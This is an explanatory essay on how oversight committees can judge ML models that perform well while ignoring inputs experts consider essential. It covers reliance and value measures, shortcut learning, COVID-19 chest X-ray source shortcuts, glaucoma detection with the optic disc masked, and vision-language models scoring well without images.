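# Should overseers trust a successful AI that ignores inputs experts call essential?

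## How a model can succeed without an input experts call essential

Machine-learning models sometimes perform well without using information that experts consider essential. Suppose a hospital committee is considering a model that flags emergency patients who need urgent treatment. On last year's records, the model was right more often than the hospital's clinicians. An engineer then changes the entry for a warning sign that every clinician on the committee learned to look for first, and the model's output stays the same. The committee has to work out whether the model uses something the clinicians missed or a coincidental pattern in last year's records that will not hold next year.

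The committee is the overseer in this scene because it decides whether anyone may use the system, and on what conditions. The model by itself is only a predictor. It takes in measurements and returns a number, such as the probability that a patient is having a heart attack. Once somebody acts on that number, the predictor becomes part of a policy, a rule that turns observations into actions or recommendations, and its mistakes start to have consequences. Weather models without physical equations and chess programs that break textbook principles raise the same problem.

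### Three things people mean by "ignoring"

Sometimes a model ignores an input because nobody supplied it. Equations that estimate the risk of heart disease usually take blood measurements such as cholesterol, but versions for clinics without a laboratory use substitutes such as body mass index or waist-to-hip ratio. *Discrimination and calibration performances of non-laboratory-based and laboratory-based cardiovascular risk predictions* (Alemu, Alemu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nine studies, with about 1.24 million participants, that had tried both versions on the same people. It compared the versions using the c-statistic. For yes-or-no outcomes, this is the same as the AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random person who has the condition above a random person who does not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.0. The median score was 0.74 both with and without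 the blood tests, and the median gap between paired versions was 0.01.

That result offers limited reassurance, because the AUC depends only on how a model ranks people. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that dividing every probability from a cancer model by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, even though a woman at extremely high risk would then seem not to need major surgery. They hold that a high AUC alone never makes a model useful.

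In other cases the model receives the input, but changing it has no effect on the output. This is the committee's situation, and it alarms specialists most because the information was available to the model.

A model may also use the input but have other evidence that outweighs it. For example, the warning sign might raise a patient's estimated risk from 4% to 9% at a hospital that treats anyone above 10%. The sign more than doubles the estimate but doesn't change the decision. An auditor who sees the probabilities will report that the model uses the sign, and may then ask whether it deserved more weight, but one who sees only decisions will report that the model ignores it.

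### Reliance and value

Two quantities help to keep these situations apart. One describes a particular model and the other describes the world the model works in.

Reliance is the average change in a model's output when one input changes and the rest stay fixed. Write $f$ for the model, $X_j$ for the input in question, $X_{-j}$ for all the other inputs and $X'_j$ for a replacement value. Then

$$r_j(f)=\mathbb{E}\,\big|\,f(X'_j,X_{-j})-f(X_j,X_{-j})\,\big| ,$$

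where the average runs over the people in the population and over the replacement values.

When a test replaces an input's values to see whether a model relies on it, unrealistic replacements can make a useless input look important. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with a linear model trained on artificial data, in which two inputs were nearly identical and unrelated to the outcome. The model added 0.36 times one input and subtracted 0.36 times the other, so the two terms almost cancelled. Replacing one input with random values broke the cancellation and made that input look important. *LUCID* (Wang, Katta and colleagues, 2026) therefore draws replacements only from values that are plausible given everything else in the record, so a bicycle-hire model is never tested with a summer temperature on a winter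 day.

Wang and colleagues show that, with replacements of that kind, reliance in a given case can be zero for three reasons: the model does not use the input, the other inputs already fix its value, or every plausible value leads to the same output. People normally have only the first in mind. They also show that a single average for the whole population can hide variation. In the bicycle data, reliance on temperature and humidity changes substantially over the day. A model could rely heavily on a warning sign in a few patients and hardly at all in the rest, and its average reliance would be close to zero.

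The value of an input is the lowest achievable error without it minus the lowest achievable error with it:

$$v_j=\min_{g}\,\mathbb{E}\,L\big(Y,g(X_{-j})\big)\;-\;\min_{h}\,\mathbb{E}\,L\big(Y,h(X)\big) .$$

Here $Y$ is the true outcome, $L$ measures the error, $g$ ranges over all models that lack the input and $h$ over all models that have it. Value is never negative, because a model with every input can always ignore one. Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, define the same quantity with performance in place of error. They separate it from reliance because an input may have high value for prediction and still play a minimal part in one particular model. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, describe how common this is. Many models may fit the same data almost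 equally well while relying on entirely different inputs, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. Zero reliance on the warning sign in the committee's model is therefore not evidence that the sign is worthless.

When is zero reliance harmless? If a model has zero reliance on input $j$, its output on that population depends on the other inputs alone. Let $R(f)$ be its error, $R^*$ the lowest achievable error with all inputs and $R^*_{-j}$ the lowest achievable without $j$. Then

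$$R(f)-R^*=\big[R(f)-R^*_{-j}\big]+v_j .$$

The bracket is the error that the model could remove by making better use of the inputs it already has. The remaining term is the error added by ignoring $j$. If $v_j$ is zero, ignoring $j$ adds no error, and the specialists' objection doesn't hold for that population, however odd the model looks. If $v_j$ is positive, the model has this added error no matter how well it uses its other inputs. It may still beat the clinicians, who can use the sign and yet fall short of $R^*$ for other reasons, such as fatigue or difficulty weighing twenty measurements at once.

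All of this holds only for a given population, set of companion inputs and measure of error. Ewald and colleagues construct an outcome whose average depends on one input and whose spread depends on another. The best guess under squared error is the average, so the input that governs the spread has no value by that measure, but a flood engineer, who cares about extremes, would find it indispensable.

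Specialists' views of which inputs matter often differ from what a model uses because an input can be associated with an outcome without being needed to predict it. Ewald and colleagues imagine a doctor with several biomarkers who might ask whether one of them is associated with the disease, whether it is strictly necessary for the best possible prediction, or whether some chosen set of the others could replace it. Clinical training mostly teaches doctors the answer to the first question. An expert who has seen a sign accompany an illness for thirty years may call it essential for that reason, but it is necessary only if it adds information that the other measurements lack. Experts can also wrongly dismiss an input because they studied it alone. Two inputs may each be useless separately but determine the outcome together, as when an alarm sounds only if exactly one of two switches is on.

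### Five explanations of the same success

At least five things could explain why a model does well without an input that experts call essential, and sometimes several apply at once.

A model may succeed without the input because other inputs carry the same useful information. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, give the example of house prices, where the number of rooms and the floor area overlap. A model that has one may need little from the other. Its success does not prove that the shared information is unimportant. Wang and colleagues warn that when two inputs predict each other well, such as temperature and season, each can score low by itself even though the pair is important. The remedy is to test them as a group.

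A model may succeed without an essential input because a legitimate proxy carries the same information. A proxy is a feature that stands in for another because the two occur together, and it is legitimate when that link is dependable wherever people will use the model. The heart-risk equations rely on proxies to some extent, though age, blood pressure and smoking appear in the versions with and without laboratory data and probably account for most of the ranking. Proxies can still miss differences between individuals. In the World Health Organization's 2019 equation for women, the laboratory version multiplies the rate of heart attack or coronary death by 2.91 for a woman with diabetes. The version without laboratory data does not include diabetes, so two women who differ only in that respect get the same score. Alemu and colleagues conclude that omitting the laboratory measurements considerably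 changes predicted risk for people whose levels are far from average, even when the AUC barely changes.

The model may be using a shortcut in place of the input. A shortcut predicts the answer in the available data but not in the conditions where people will use the model.

The input may also matter only in cases too rare to noticeably affect the model's average performance. Or the experts may have been wrong, either because the input was never very informative or because the model uses a predictive feature they had overlooked or undervalued, one that stays predictive under new conditions and makes the old input redundant.

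A good average score on familiar data fits every one of these accounts. They part company when conditions change.

| Why the model succeeds | What should happen under new conditions |
|---|---|
| The input is redundant | Performance holds while the overlapping inputs stay available and keep moving together. It falls if the reading the model depends on goes missing. |
| A legitimate proxy carries it | Performance holds wherever the link holds and weakens as the link loosens, with errors gathering among people in whom the two come apart. |
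| A shortcut replaces it | Performance drops sharply, perhaps to chance or below, once the coincidence ends. |
| It matters only in rare cases | The average holds while the mix of cases stays the same and falls as the rare cases become commoner. The failures are already present in the old data. |
| The experts were wrong | Performance holds across places and periods, including in the cases where experts expected the input to matter most. |

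Whether a feature is a proxy or a shortcut depends on where the model will be used. A feature that reliably tracks the disease in one hospital network may be a sound proxy for a model used only there, but a shortcut for a model sold more widely.

### A warning sign in one patient in a hundred

Rare cases deserve some arithmetic, because they can defeat an overseer who has done nothing obviously careless. Suppose the committee's warning sign appears in 1% of patients. The model is right in 95% of ordinary cases and in 20% of cases with the sign. Clinicians are right in 90% of both. Among 10,000 patients:

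| | 9,900 patients without the sign | 100 patients with the sign | All 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 9,405 (95%) | 20 (20%) | 9,425 (94.25%) |
| Clinicians right | 8,910 (90%) | 90 (90%) | 9,000 (90%) |

The model's overall accuracy is more than four percentage points higher than the clinicians', but it gets four out of five wrong among the hundred patients with the sign. Matching the clinicians on those patients would raise its overall accuracy by only 0.7 points, to 94.95%, a difference that could easily be mistaken for noise. A test on 500 patients would include about five with the sign, too few to establish anything about that group. Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, although a missed emergency usually does more harm than a false alarm.

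The model's lead also depends on the mix of patients. If a share $p$ of them has the sign, the model's accuracy is $0.95-0.75p$, which falls below the clinicians' 90% once $p$ exceeds about 6.7%. The share might well be higher at a specialist centre that receives suspicious cases from other hospitals. At 10%, the same model would be right in 87.5% of cases.

Real data contain groups of this kind. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) named the problem, in which a dataset contains unrecognised subsets of cases and a model's average performance hides how well it does on them. The study found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets, which tended to be rare, poorly labelled, hard to tell apart by eye or accompanied by misleading cues. The committee in the example knows which sign to look at, but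 records often have no column for the subset that matters. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) reports that algorithms that search for such groups automatically can reveal performance gaps that ordinary evaluation misses, though checking that the groups are real remains difficult.

### Shortcut learning

The idea that a learner can pass a test by the wrong route is older than machine learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes laboratory rats that seemed to navigate a maze by fine differences in colour, even though rats have poor colour vision. The rats were actually smelling the paint, and the ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for odour.

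The same article treated many scattered failures of neural networks as one phenomenon. In its toy example, a network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network scored well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when Geirhos and colleagues controlled for position, it did no better than random guessing. It had learned to use the objects' positions and ignored their shape, the one input that any person would call essential.

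At least three rules fit the original pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, which works because the moons were smaller. More pictures with the same arrangement could not distinguish between these rules, however many were added. The example also shows a limit of the reasoning about value. As long as position reveals the answer, shape has a value of exactly zero, and a model that ignores it loses nothing. If the objects are scattered at random, the value of shape rises sharply. An overseer who calculated that value on the training population would have concluded that ignoring shape was harmless, and would have been right for that population.

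Geirhos and colleagues fault a model's rule when it fails to carry over to new conditions, not whenever it differs from the human rule. They write that which solution counts as the intended one depends on who is judging, and that in medicine one may want a model that improves on human judgement.

Researchers still disagree about how to define a shortcut. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, find three definitions in use. Under the first, a shortcut is a feature that works on familiar data but fails when the data change. Under the second, it is any feature whose link with the answer is not causal, and under the third, any feature that tiny deliberate alterations can disrupt. The first definition suits the overseer's decision better than the causal one, because it counts a feature as a shortcut only if the feature stops working.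 The causal definition would include a falling barometer, which does not cause the storm, even though sailors had good reason to rely on barometers.

A recent formal version comes from Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*. They split a model's input into a core part and a spurious part that satisfy two conditions:

$$z_{\text{spurious}}\not\perp_{\text{train}} y \mid z_{\text{core}}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}}\perp_{\text{deploy}} y \mid z_{\text{core}} .$$

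During training, the spurious part carries information about the answer $y$ that the core part lacks, but in use it carries no such information. Shortcut learning means relying on the spurious part.

Models pick up such features partly because they are easy to learn. Li and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits whose colour correlated with the right answer. The networks learned the colour quickly and only later came to rely mainly on the digit itself. Random noise in the images made them rely more on colour, although the noise was unrelated to the answer. Li and colleagues note that large language models also exploit quirks of particular datasets, so greater size has not solved the problem.

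### Tests that can tell the explanations apart

Ordinary testing holds back a random part of the data and scores the model on it. Delzer and Bender (2026) explain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that this misses shortcuts because the held-back data often contains the same misleading correlation as the rest. Accuracy then stays high until the model is used where that correlation is gone. Three other kinds of test are better at finding shortcuts, and each checks for something different.

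Ablation removes all or part of an input and measures how performance changes. If researchers leave the trained model unchanged, the result shows how much that model depends on what they removed. They can also retrain the model without the missing part, which shows how well it can perform with the remaining data. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) describes both procedures. Their results can differ, because a trained model's performance may collapse without an input but barely drop if the model is retrained without it.

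A counterfactual test changes one thing, holds the rest fixed and compares the model's response with the correct one. This requires a case where the correct response is known, and Tanaka and colleagues found an unusually clear example. Their models predict which of two search algorithms will do better on a given mathematical problem. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they find, not their size, so stretching the values unevenly while keeping their order cannot change which algorithm does better, and a sound model's predictions should not change either. The best-scoring model explained 85% of the variation in results on the original problems but only 23% on the stretched ones. A plainer model, restricted to features that stretching cannot affect, explained 45% on both. Comparing the two models only on the original problems would therefore have led to the wrong choice.

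External validation tests a model on data from a different place, machine or period than its training data. Van Calster and colleagues discuss a model for ovarian tumours whose developers used 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. Its AUC was 0.91 on 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019. A good result is evidence that the model doesn't rely on shortcuts that would fail in the new data. But the model may still rely on a shortcut that works in both datasets, and its average performance can hide poor performance on a rare group, so the overseer has to ask how the new data differed from the old.

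## Chest X-rays without lungs and eye photographs without the optic disc

Researchers have taken two kinds of medical image, removed the part a specialist would examine first, and trained networks on what was left. The networks still performed well. For chest X-rays from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, this exposed a flaw in how research groups had assembled their data. Good performance on photographs of the back of the eye probably reflects real signs of disease that doctors can barely see. The scores look much the same in both cases, so other evidence is needed to tell them apart.

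### X-rays with the lungs blacked out

In early 2020 there were few public X-rays of people with COVID-19, and most research groups took theirs from a single online collection. For comparison, they added X-rays of uninfected people from older collections. Groups reported high accuracy. One reached 98% using 50 images from the COVID-19 collection and 50 of healthy people from a set on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. But the patients in the Kaggle set were all children, so a network could have done well just by telling adults from children.

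Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, measured how well a network could identify which collection an X-ray came from with hardly any of the lungs visible. They used the COVID-19 collection, which then held 144 images, the Kaggle set, and two large American collections, NIH and CheXpert. They covered the centre of every image with a black square, up to 300 pixels wide on images whose shorter side was 360 pixels, and trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, on the masked images. For every pair of collections, the AUC was between about 0.92 and 0.999. Evening out the contrast and trimming the images to similar proportions barely changed these results.

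The border of a chest X-ray contains almost no information about a lung infection, but plenty about where and how a hospital took the image. If every COVID-19 image comes from one collection and every other image comes from elsewhere, a network that recognises collections will appear to recognise COVID-19. This shortcut would fail in a hospital where infected and uninfected patients use the same machine, because the source of an image would no longer predict the diagnosis.

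Maguolo and Nanni then tried a stricter protocol, which holds out a whole source. They trained a network to separate COVID-19 images from images in two of the other collections, then tested it on new COVID-19 images mixed with images from the remaining collection. Recognizing the familiar collections should help much less in this test. The AUC fell to 0.68 with the NIH images held out and 0.62 with CheXpert held out. With the children's X-rays held out, it was 0.36 or 0.42, depending on how the researchers divided the COVID-19 images.

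The black squares still covered the lungs in this experiment, so almost no legitimate evidence of infection was left and the ideal score was 0.5. These figures therefore don't prove that COVID-19 detectors fail on new data. The score of 0.36 is a bad sign because it is too far below 0.5. The network usually ranked the children's X-rays as more likely to show COVID-19 than the real COVID-19 images. Maguolo and Nanni's explanation is that the network had learned what the two familiar collections looked like and treated anything else as COVID-19, and the children's X-rays resembled those collections least. Holding out a source therefore weakened the shortcut without removing it. Maguolo and Nanni recommend that anyone who reports a result on these COVID-19 images also report how well a network can recognise the source, so that readers can see how much of the score might have nothing to do with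 the lungs.

### Did the detectors take the shortcut?

Maguolo and Nanni had shown that a shortcut was available, but not that a detector with a full view of the lungs would use it. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) tested whether it would in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They built detectors in the same way as the published ones, with 408 images from the online COVID-19 collection and 112,120 from the NIH. They also trained detectors on a more carefully combined dataset, in which the images of both infected and uninfected patients came from the Valencia region of Spain.

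Each kind of detector had an AUC above 0.99 on new images from its own sources, but DeGrave and colleagues found AUCs of only 0.70 to 0.76 on the other group's images. The detectors had lost about half of their advantage over guessing, or slightly more. Simpler networks lost as much. Performance also didn't improve when the researchers counted patients as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on the X-ray. The Spanish images were therefore not harder simply because many infected patients had normal-looking lungs.

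The most direct evidence came from counterfactual tests. X-rays usually carry a small text marker that shows which side of the patient is which, and its style differed between the collections. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between an X-ray of an infected patient and one of an uninfected patient. The detector's estimate for the uninfected patient rose from about one in a million to about one in two. Almost none of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had as large an effect. The infected patient's estimate fell only from above 99.9% to about 99%. The researchers also moved an uninfected patient's shoulders up to the top corners of the picture, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 images. This raised the estimate several hundredfold, although it stayed below 1%.

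The detectors made some use of the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues also trained a second kind of network to make X-rays from each group resemble those from the other, and it changed the haziness of the lungs as well as the markers and borders. They concluded that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the detectors' performance.

They also give a reason to distrust even the 0.70 to 0.76. Networks can identify a patient's sex from an X-ray, and whether the beam entered from the front or the back, and both abilities carry over to new hospitals. If sex or beam direction differs between infected and uninfected patients in the same way at the training hospital and the new one, a detector can rely on that difference at both, and external validation will not catch it.

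The University of Washington's Allen School, where the three researchers worked, reported in 2021 that several hospitals had installed at least one of the models the researchers criticised, COVID-Net. It was unclear whether anyone had used it to treat patients. DeGrave thought doctors rarely or never used such models clinically, mainly because they had a laboratory test.

### Cropping to the lungs does not remove the problem

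An obvious remedy is to reverse the ablation by keeping the lungs and deleting everything else. In *Are Data Augmentation and Segmentation Always Necessary?*, Swaraj, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) cite Maguolo and Nanni's result and conclude that reliable COVID-19 detection requires cutting the images down to the lungs.

But Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, found that the lungs also reveal where an image came from. They took 100,000 chest X-rays from each of four large public collections, stored them all in the same format and size, and trained networks to identify the source. When they kept only the heart, the lungs and the large vessels between them, their best network was right 99% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It was still right 89% of the time when they reduced each X-ray to thin white outlines of the organs on a black background.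 Dack and Dai suggest that differences between the patient populations might explain some of this. A detector that uses only lung tissue may still be recognising the hospital, whatever the cause.

Shortcuts can also lie inside the chest. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, so a drain in an X-ray is a strong clue that the patient has the condition. But the drain appears only after someone has diagnosed the condition, so a detector would be useful only for patients without drains. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites an earlier finding that one network detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.94 in images with drains and 0.77 in images without them.

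Better data collection helps more than cropping. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek advise that every hospital in a study supply images of both infected and uninfected patients. An image's source then no longer perfectly predicts the diagnosis. If the disease is more common at one hospital than at another, the source will still partly predict it, and that can still be misleading. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* describes a network trained on X-rays from two American hospital systems with different rates of pneumonia. The network's AUC was 0.93 on new images from those two systems and 0.82 at a third. Ranking patients only by their hospital system's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.86 on the two original systems.

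Careful curation seems to help with some cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested four COVID-19 collections for differences in sharpness and contrast between images of infected and uninfected patients. It found them in COVIDx, which computer scientists assembled, but not in the three collections that medical professionals curated. Source recognition is also spreading as a check on data. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026), for example, applies it to three collections of breast X-rays.

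Training on images from a single source doesn't stop a network from using clues outside the lungs, as Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) found in *Mask of truth*. They used 93,203 X-rays from PadChest, which comes from one Spanish hospital, so the network couldn't gain anything by recognising the source. After they removed a rectangle containing the lungs and retrained the network, its AUC was still at least 0.74 for all five conditions they studied, including pneumonia and fluid around the lungs. A simple model given only the patient's year of birth, sex and the direction of the beam scored between 0.60 and 0.77, so such information could account for part of the result, though not all of it. Pacemakers were also a clue to enlarged hearts.

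Sourget and colleagues also showed images to a radiology resident, who found only 2 of the 35 conditions present in the images without lungs. This makes a shortcut more likely but doesn't prove one, because a network may detect real signs that people cannot, as seems to be the case with the eye photographs.

### Eye photographs with the optic disc removed

Glaucoma, a leading cause of blindness, gradually destroys the fibres of the optic nerve. These fibres run across the retina at the back of the eye and leave it together at the optic disc, a round patch that is easy to see in a photograph. The disc has a hollow in the middle called the cup. As fibres die, the rim around the cup gets thinner and the cup gets larger, so specialists judge the disease largely by the cup-to-disc ratio, the height of the cup divided by the height of the disc.

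Hemelings, Elen and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning on fundus images detects glaucoma beyond the optic disc*, used 13,551 photographs of 3,592 people from a glaucoma clinic in Leuven, Belgium. A little over half had glaucoma. The researchers covered the disc with a black circle and trained a new network for each circle size. The disc averages about 23% of a photograph's width, and the largest circle covered 60%, so it also hid a wide ring of retina.

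The AUC was 0.94 with whole photographs, 0.92 with a circle of 20%, which leaves the edge of a typical disc visible, and 0.88 with a circle of 30%, which covers the disc. Larger circles hardly lowered it further. With the largest, it was 0.87 according to the article's main text and 0.88 according to its abstract. Hemelings and colleagues also tested their networks on REFUGE, a public set of 1,200 photographs from elsewhere, where the AUC was 0.87 with whole photographs and 0.80 with the largest circle. So the disc contains information that the rest of the eye lacks, but the AUC is only about 0.07 lower without it.

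Unlike the border of a chest X-ray, the region outside the optic disc has a known connection with the disease, glaucoma. Nerve fibres cross this region on their way to the disc and form a layer that gets thinner as they die. Hemelings and colleagues averaged saliency maps, an imperfect guide to which pixels influence a network's output, over all their test photographs. With the disc hidden, the maps highlighted areas above and below it on the side nearer the temple, where the fibre layer is thickest and glaucoma most often damages it. Doctors can see the thinning in photographs only after about half of the layer has gone. The researchers think the network most likely detects subtler changes in how the layer reflects light.

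Attempts to confirm the finding have been inconclusive. Sourget and colleagues removed the disc from photographs in a smaller collection of 1,345 images, and the AUC dropped to 0.58 or 0.44, depending on the shape of the mask, which is close to guessing. But their network scored only 0.68 with whole photographs, so it was already a poor glaucoma detector, and the result is little evidence of what a good one could find. Paul, Mallick and Sen (2026), in *Ellipse Meets Bit-Planes*, report detecting 99.3% of cases by concentrating on the fibre layer outside the disc. That figure is weak support because they used only 400 photographs, all from one hospital.

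### What retraining adds

Most earlier studies of glaucoma networks had used plain occlusion, in which researchers cover part of a picture and show it to a network they have already trained. Hemelings and colleagues instead trained a new network on covered pictures, a procedure called Remove And Retrain (ROAR). They used both methods for a second task, estimating the cup-to-disc ratio, which used 23,930 photographs, and got very different results. They measured how much of the variation in specialists' estimates the network could account for, on a scale where always guessing the average scores 0% and perfect agreement scores 100%.

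| What the network saw | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Whole photographs | 77% |
| Largest circle, no retraining | 17% |
| Largest circle, retrained | 37% |

The original network was trained on photographs that included the disc. The ratio is a measurement of the disc, so training did little to make the network use anything else. A network given only the disc and its immediate surroundings also reached 77%.

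When the researchers then covered the disc, they removed the information the original network depended on and added a large black circle of a kind that had never appeared in its training. Either change could have caused its errors. The results suggest that the unfamiliar circle mattered. The original network explained none of the variation with a circle of 20%, but 17% with a circle of 60%. The larger circle hides everything the smaller one hides and more, so lost information alone cannot explain why the network did worse with the smaller one.

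Retraining removes that difficulty. Every picture in the new network's training set has the black circle, so the circle is no longer unusual and the network has to learn from the rest of the picture. The 37% is therefore a better estimate of how much information about the ratio lies outside the disc, though it is probably an underestimate, since a better network might extract more. In terms of the earlier formulas, the drop from 77% to 37% estimates the value of the missing region.

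Retraining and occlusion can also be useful together. An overseer decides about a particular network, and retraining produces a different one. The 37% result shows that the surroundings contain information about the ratio, but not that the original network used it. For glaucoma detection, occlusion tested the original network directly. With the disc covered, that network scored at most 0.03 below the retrained ones, even though it had never seen a covered picture. It must therefore already have been able to use features outside the disc.

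Retraining can also mislead, because the shape of the mask can reveal the diagnosis. Sourget and colleagues used masks that followed the outline of each patient's disc. When they changed the mask size for only the healthy eyes or only the diseased ones, one network's AUC rose to a perfect 1.0. Hemelings and colleagues avoided this by using circles of a fixed size for everyone.

### Could the network be estimating age?

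Glaucoma becomes more common with age, and networks can estimate a person's age from a photograph of the retina. In the Leuven data, the correlation between age and glaucoma was 0.56. A network given photographs without the disc might have been estimating age instead of detecting signs of glaucoma.

| Age | Share of photographs | Share of these with glaucoma |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 8% | 0% |
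| 20–39 | 9% | 3% |
| 40–59 | 22% | 44% |
| 60–79 | 45% | 71% |
| 80 and over | 15% | 82% |

Hemelings and colleagues considered this possibility and reasoned that the network probably used age only to a limited degree, because its performance was higher than the correlation. But an AUC and a correlation are on different scales, so comparing them directly is misleading. The figures in the table imply that ranking patients by age group alone, with the oldest as most likely to have glaucoma, would give an AUC of about 0.78. The network without the disc scored 0.87 or 0.88. If the network could tell a patient's age group reliably, age could therefore account for about three quarters of its lead over guessing, but not all of it.

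The test on outside photographs is good evidence that the model didn't rely on cues peculiar to the Leuven clinic, such as how its staff set up the camera. It does less to rule out age, because older people are more likely to have glaucoma almost everywhere. Age is therefore the sort of confounder that DeGrave and colleagues warned about, one that carries over to new hospitals.

A later study by the same group, *A generalizable deep learning regression model for automated glaucoma screening* (Hemelings, Elen and colleagues, 2023), gives a further reason for caution. It tested the group's earlier glaucoma classifier on whole eye photographs from an Australian population study. The classifier's AUC was 0.76, compared with 0.87 on REFUGE, while a network the group had trained to estimate the cup-to-disc ratio scored 0.97 on the same Australians. The classifier may have learned features, including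 age, that distinguish a clinic's glaucoma patients from its other patients but help less in the general population. The study did not test that explanation, and a change of camera or of the definition of glaucoma could also have contributed.

The best evidence in the network's favour comes from the cup-to-disc task. The ratio's correlation with age was only 0.29, so age accounts for about 8% of its variation (0.29 squared). The retrained network explained 37% with the disc and a wide ring around it hidden. Most of that must come from something other than age, and thinning of the fibre layer is a good candidate because it is closely related to the ratio. This shows that the rest of the photograph contains information about the ratio beyond age, but it doesn't prove that the glaucoma network used the same features.

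Both ablations showed that a network could do well without the region specialists look at, but not whether the cues it used instead were legitimate. For the X-rays, knowing where the images came from and swapping the markers answered that question. For the eye photographs, anatomy makes a legitimate explanation likely, and age is the main alternative that hasn't been ruled out.

Comparing people of the same age would settle most of that question. Researchers would pair each glaucoma patient with someone of the same age without the disease, preferably at several new hospitals, and test the network with the disc covered. Age alone would then score 0.5. If the network stayed well above that, it would have to be using something else, and if it fell to about 0.5, it had been relying on age. Matching people by their actual age is safer than trying to erase signs of ageing from the photographs,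 which could also erase signs of glaucoma because the two overlap. *Fundus-Derived Predicted Age Acceleration in Glaucoma Patients Using Deep Learning* found that a network trained to estimate age gave higher age estimates for eyes with glaucoma than for those of matched healthy people.

The researchers could also link the network's output to the fibre layer itself by measuring the layer's thickness with a retinal scan and checking whether the output varies with it among people of the same age. Having a separate group do this work would help, because Hemelings and colleagues disclosed in an *Author Correction* (2023) that one of them had co-founded a company that received three of the models.

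An overseer would also need to know how the network performs on the patients it is meant for. Hemelings and colleagues suggest using the region around the disc when the disc is hard to judge, as it often is in very short-sighted people. Their data did not record short-sightedness, and they left out patients whose diagnosis was uncertain. The published AUCs therefore come mostly from clearer cases than those where a doctor would most want help.

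## Models that answer X-ray questions without the X-ray

The networks that read chest X-rays and eye photographs still performed well when part of an image was removed. Vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, can perform well without the picture at all. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave leading models standard questions about images without attaching the images, and the models kept most of their accuracy. Either the questions gave away their answers or the models were making little use of images, and later experiments suggest that both are partly true.

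### Benchmark questions with the image left out

Developers compare vision-language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Asadi and colleagues used six. Three are medical: VQA-RAD has yes-or-no questions about radiology images, MicroVQA covers microscopy, and MedXpertQA-MM has expert-level clinical questions. The others, including MMMU-Pro, test academic subjects and the understanding of video. The researchers ran four of the strongest models of the time (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) with the images and again without them. They kept the prompts the same, so in the second run the models still received an instruction to answer from an image. The mirage score compares the two runs:

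$$\text{mirage score}=\frac{\text{accuracy without the image}}{\text{accuracy with the image}}\times 100\% .$$

The models' average scores across the six benchmarks were between 70% and 80%. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks towards the top.

These figures include lucky guesses. If a model answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly with the images, coin-flip guesses would give a mirage score of 71% (50/70). Questions in MedXpertQA-MM have five options, so guessing scores about 20%. GPT-5.1 scored 43.9% without images and 65.5% with them, a mirage score of 67%, but it kept only 53% of its lead over guessing. Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.9% without images and 77.8% with them, and kept 31% of its lead. Asadi and colleagues write that every model's accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them, but their own results contradict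 this for Gemini 3 Pro on MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA. The models kept a good deal of their accuracy without images, but less than the headline figures suggest.

### A text-only model at the top of an X-ray benchmark

*ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on 160,000 sets of chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model that cannot process images on 100,000 of the benchmark's public questions and answers. The model had 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. On held-out questions, it outscored all the frontier models in the comparison and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%.

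The radiologists were three residents, doctors still training in the specialty. According to Pal and colleagues, they scored 66%, 70% and 77% on a sample of 200 cases. The text-only model had trained on 100,000 questions produced by the same process as the test. So the result is weak evidence that AI reads X-rays better than doctors, but it does prove that the text alone holds enough information to top the benchmark.

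Some of that information probably comes from how Pal and colleagues built the questions. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write the questions from radiologists' reports, without the X-rays. GPT-4o took each correct option from a real report and made up the wrong ones, and it may have worded the two kinds differently. With 100,000 examples, another language model could learn such differences even if no person would notice them. Asadi and colleagues did not work out which cues their model used.

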